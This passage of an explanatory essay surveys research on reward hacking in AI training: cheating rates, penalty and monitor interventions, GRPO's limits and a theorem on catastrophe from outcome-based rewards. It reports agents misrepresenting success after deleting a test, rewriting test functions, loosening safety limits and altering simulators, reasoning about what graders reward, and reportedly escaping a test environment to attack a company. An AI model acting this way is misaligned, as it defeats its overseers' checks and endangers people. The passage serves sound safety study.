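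Other measurements are also well above 1 in 1,000. The *Reward Hacking Benchmark* reports reward-hacking rates from 0% to 13.9% across 13 models. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) reports severe cases of misrepresenting success in about 2% of 8,600 real coding sessions. One agent said it had converted a set of tests after deleting one that it couldn't convert. Reward Hacking in the Wild, in *Your AIs don't do what you want*, lists 3,607 user-reported incidents, 121 of them with irreversible or critical harm. Nobody has verified these reports, and they do not give a failure rate without the total number of uses.

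The measured rate of cheating also depends on how closely auditors look. Kouremetis (2026) notes in *Every Model Cheats* that an earlier audit of a cybersecurity benchmark found cheating in 0.3% of its logs. Kouremetis's own audit of 1,518 runs on 23 tasks found cheating in 37.1% of the successful ones when the prompt did not forbid it. The two figures have different denominators, but that cannot account for most of the gap.

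Reward hacking often raises the reward, so training makes it more common, whereas an insulin overdose lowers the reward but is too rare for training to remove. Because reward hacking is more common, it is easier to study, and a few hundred episodes can show whether a change has worked. But success against reward hacking is weak evidence about failures with a rate of 1 in 1,000 or lower, because most training batches contain no examples of them.

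### Removing the reward for cheating

In an early attempt to make a language model's failures very rare, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) trained a classifier to reject story continuations in which someone gets hurt (*Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability*). They did not use reinforcement learning. They paid people to find injuries that the classifier missed and added these to its training data. People could still find misses afterwards, but the time needed to find one roughly doubled, from 13 to 26 minutes with a search tool and from 20 to 44 minutes without one. The classifier's performance on ordinary text did not get worse.

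Newer experiments change the reward. *Countdown-Code* (2026) reports that subtracting a penalty for each cheating answer reduced cheating in a 7-billion-parameter model that had already learned to cheat from examples. The effect carried over to problems from outside the training task. With larger penalties, the cheating rate fell from 38% to 15% on one set of coding problems and from 14% to 3% on another, while honest performance kept improving during training. Deleting the cheating examples before reinforcement learning began worked better, keeping cheating near zero throughout.

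Jiang and colleagues penalised cheating with a classifier that reads a model's internal states while it writes code. Cheating fell from 82–91% of successful solutions to 1–5%, and the model could still solve problems honestly. But the prompts had told the model to pass the tests by any means. With a neutral prompt, it took shortcuts in only 0.9% of 4,000 episodes. The experiment shows that a penalty can suppress cheating that the prompt encourages, but not that it can reduce a rate already below 1%.

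Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) found less favourable results with a larger number of training runs. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, they trained a 4-billion-parameter model on three tasks with loopholes, using ten seeds per setting. In the coding task, the model could replace the function that tested its code. A run counted as reward hacking if cheating answers outnumbered correct ones, or if correct answers became very rare. Most runs still ended in reward hacking when the researchers applied a simple penalty to every answer that a detector flagged. The resulting models wrote correct code far less often than models trained without the loophole.

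A detector's accuracy before training was a poor predictor of its usefulness. Simulated detectors that made random mistakes 10% or 30% of the time matched or outperformed real detectors that were at least as accurate, because random mistakes give the model no pattern to learn. This supports the warning that training against a test can ruin it. A detector built from the cheating answers of three earlier runs suppressed cheating in reruns with the same seeds and in seven new runs. Adding easier problems also reduced cheating, perhaps because honest attempts then succeeded more often. In the other two tasks, the best designs brought cheating back to its level before training.

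The training algorithm may also limit what a penalty can do. Wong and colleagues used GRPO, in which the model answers each prompt several times, here 16. The algorithm rates each answer by subtracting the group's average reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If 15 answers earn the same reward and one incurs a penalty K, the rating of the failed answer is

−(15K/16) / (K√15/16) = −√15 ≈ −3.9,

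however large K is. Suppose that half of the answers take a risky shortcut that earns slightly more, and that rewards are otherwise equal. In a group without a failure, dividing by the tiny standard deviation turns that slight gain into a large difference in ratings. By this calculation, training favours the shortcut on average unless it fails about one time in six, even with an enormous penalty. Other differences in reward would shrink the shortcut's advantage, but raising the penalty still stops helping once it accounts for most of the spread in the group. The break-even rule for penalties therefore does not hold for this algorithm.

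Corrections after training can leave gaps too. In an Anthropic study described by The Decoder, researchers used reinforcement learning from human feedback on a model that had learned to cheat. The model then behaved well in conversation, but not in programming. The researchers also tried telling the model during training that exploiting loopholes was allowed, so that it would not associate cheating with wider misconduct. In *Countdown-Code*, this approach held back honest performance early in training, and performance only partly recovered later.

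The most direct remedy is to stop rewarding misaligned behaviour. After cybersecurity incidents involving its models, Anthropic renewed its efforts to fix or remove training environments that reward such behaviour. It acknowledged that its pre-release tests had not revealed how severe the problem was.

### Catastrophe from a competent policy

An insulin overdose is a mistake by a policy that usually does well. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, argue that a highly capable agent could cause a catastrophe without making any mistake, by pursuing the wrong objective well. Their argument concerns rewards that depend only on outcomes:

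1. The designer's reward only approximates what people want.
2. A capable agent brings about the outcome with the highest reward among those it can reach.
3. Most conceivable outcomes are far worse for people than the present. An untrained agent is safe because it lacks the skill to bring them about.
4. The reward must therefore pick out a good outcome. Because the designer doesn't know which outcomes will be within reach, it must also pick out many alternatives.

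In one example, an energy company rewards a coding agent for reducing power cuts and passing simulated safety tests. Most power cuts come from protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety limits that trigger them, then alters the simulator so that its code still passes. These changes raise the reward and create a serious risk of a catastrophic blackout.

The main theorem puts a lower bound on the information, in bits, that a safe reward must contain about people's preferences:

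information ≥ D / p.

Here p is the highest probability with which a capable agent could bring about any particular outcome, averaged over the environments it might face. D depends on the lowest acceptable value, v, and on u, the value from optimising an unrelated reward plus half its standard deviation:

D = v log₂(v/u) + (1 − v) log₂((1 − v)/(1 − u)).

If v is 0.5, u is 0.001 and p is one in a million, D is about 4 bits and the reward needs at least 4 million bits, or half a megabyte. Marklund and colleagues suggest that describing just one outcome for the coding agent might take far more, perhaps terabytes, and that the reward might have to cover millions or billions of outcomes. Their conclusion depends on these figures, which the theorem does not establish. The theorem also assumes that the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of another. The researchers relax this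 assumption by grouping similar outcomes, but a learned reward may generalise beyond those groups.

Marklund and colleagues accept that a designer can penalise any particular failure after identifying it, but they object that there are too many possible failures to list. The penalties in *Countdown-Code* also reduced cheating on new problems, so a designer need not list every case separately. But new kinds of failure can keep appearing. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) describes a method that adds penalties as new bad habits emerge in training. For a counselling model, it added them at steps 30, 47, 87 and 177 of 200, so the list was still growing near the end. These habits were mild, such as restating a client's words at length before asking a question.

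Instructions have a similar weakness. When Kouremetis listed prohibited behaviours in the prompt and warned of automatic failure, cheating fell from 33.0% to 8.5%. Some of the remaining cheating shifted to other methods, and four of the 22 models cheated more.

Penalising specific failures also does not change the objective of a model that has learned to pursue whatever its grader rewards. OpenAI calls this reward-seeking, and reports that training checkpoints of several frontier models reasoned explicitly about what the grader would reward. Apollo Research reports that reinforcement learning can increase reward-seeking during training. Such a model would avoid a penalised action only when it expected the penalty.

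In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face to get the answers to a cybersecurity benchmark. Wong and colleagues note that some people explain the incident as reward hacking. If so, the harm depended on the agents' skill, because less capable agents would not have escaped. More test episodes with a weaker model would not have revealed such a failure. The forecasts of Jones and colleagues would also have missed it, because they extrapolate to more queries of the same model.

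Marklund and colleagues suggest limiting how hard the agent optimises, by stopping training early or keeping the policy close to its starting point. They prove that, under mild conditions and with a strong enough limit, even a reward that contains little information can produce better results than an uninformed policy. Wong and colleagues penalised departures from the original model, but reward hacking still emerged, so such a limit may be too weak at its usual setting. Marklund and colleagues also propose updating the reward as people see what the agent does. Their theory does not settle what happens when developers stop training and release a fixed model, because such a model no longer explicitly optimises a reward, though it may still act as if it did.
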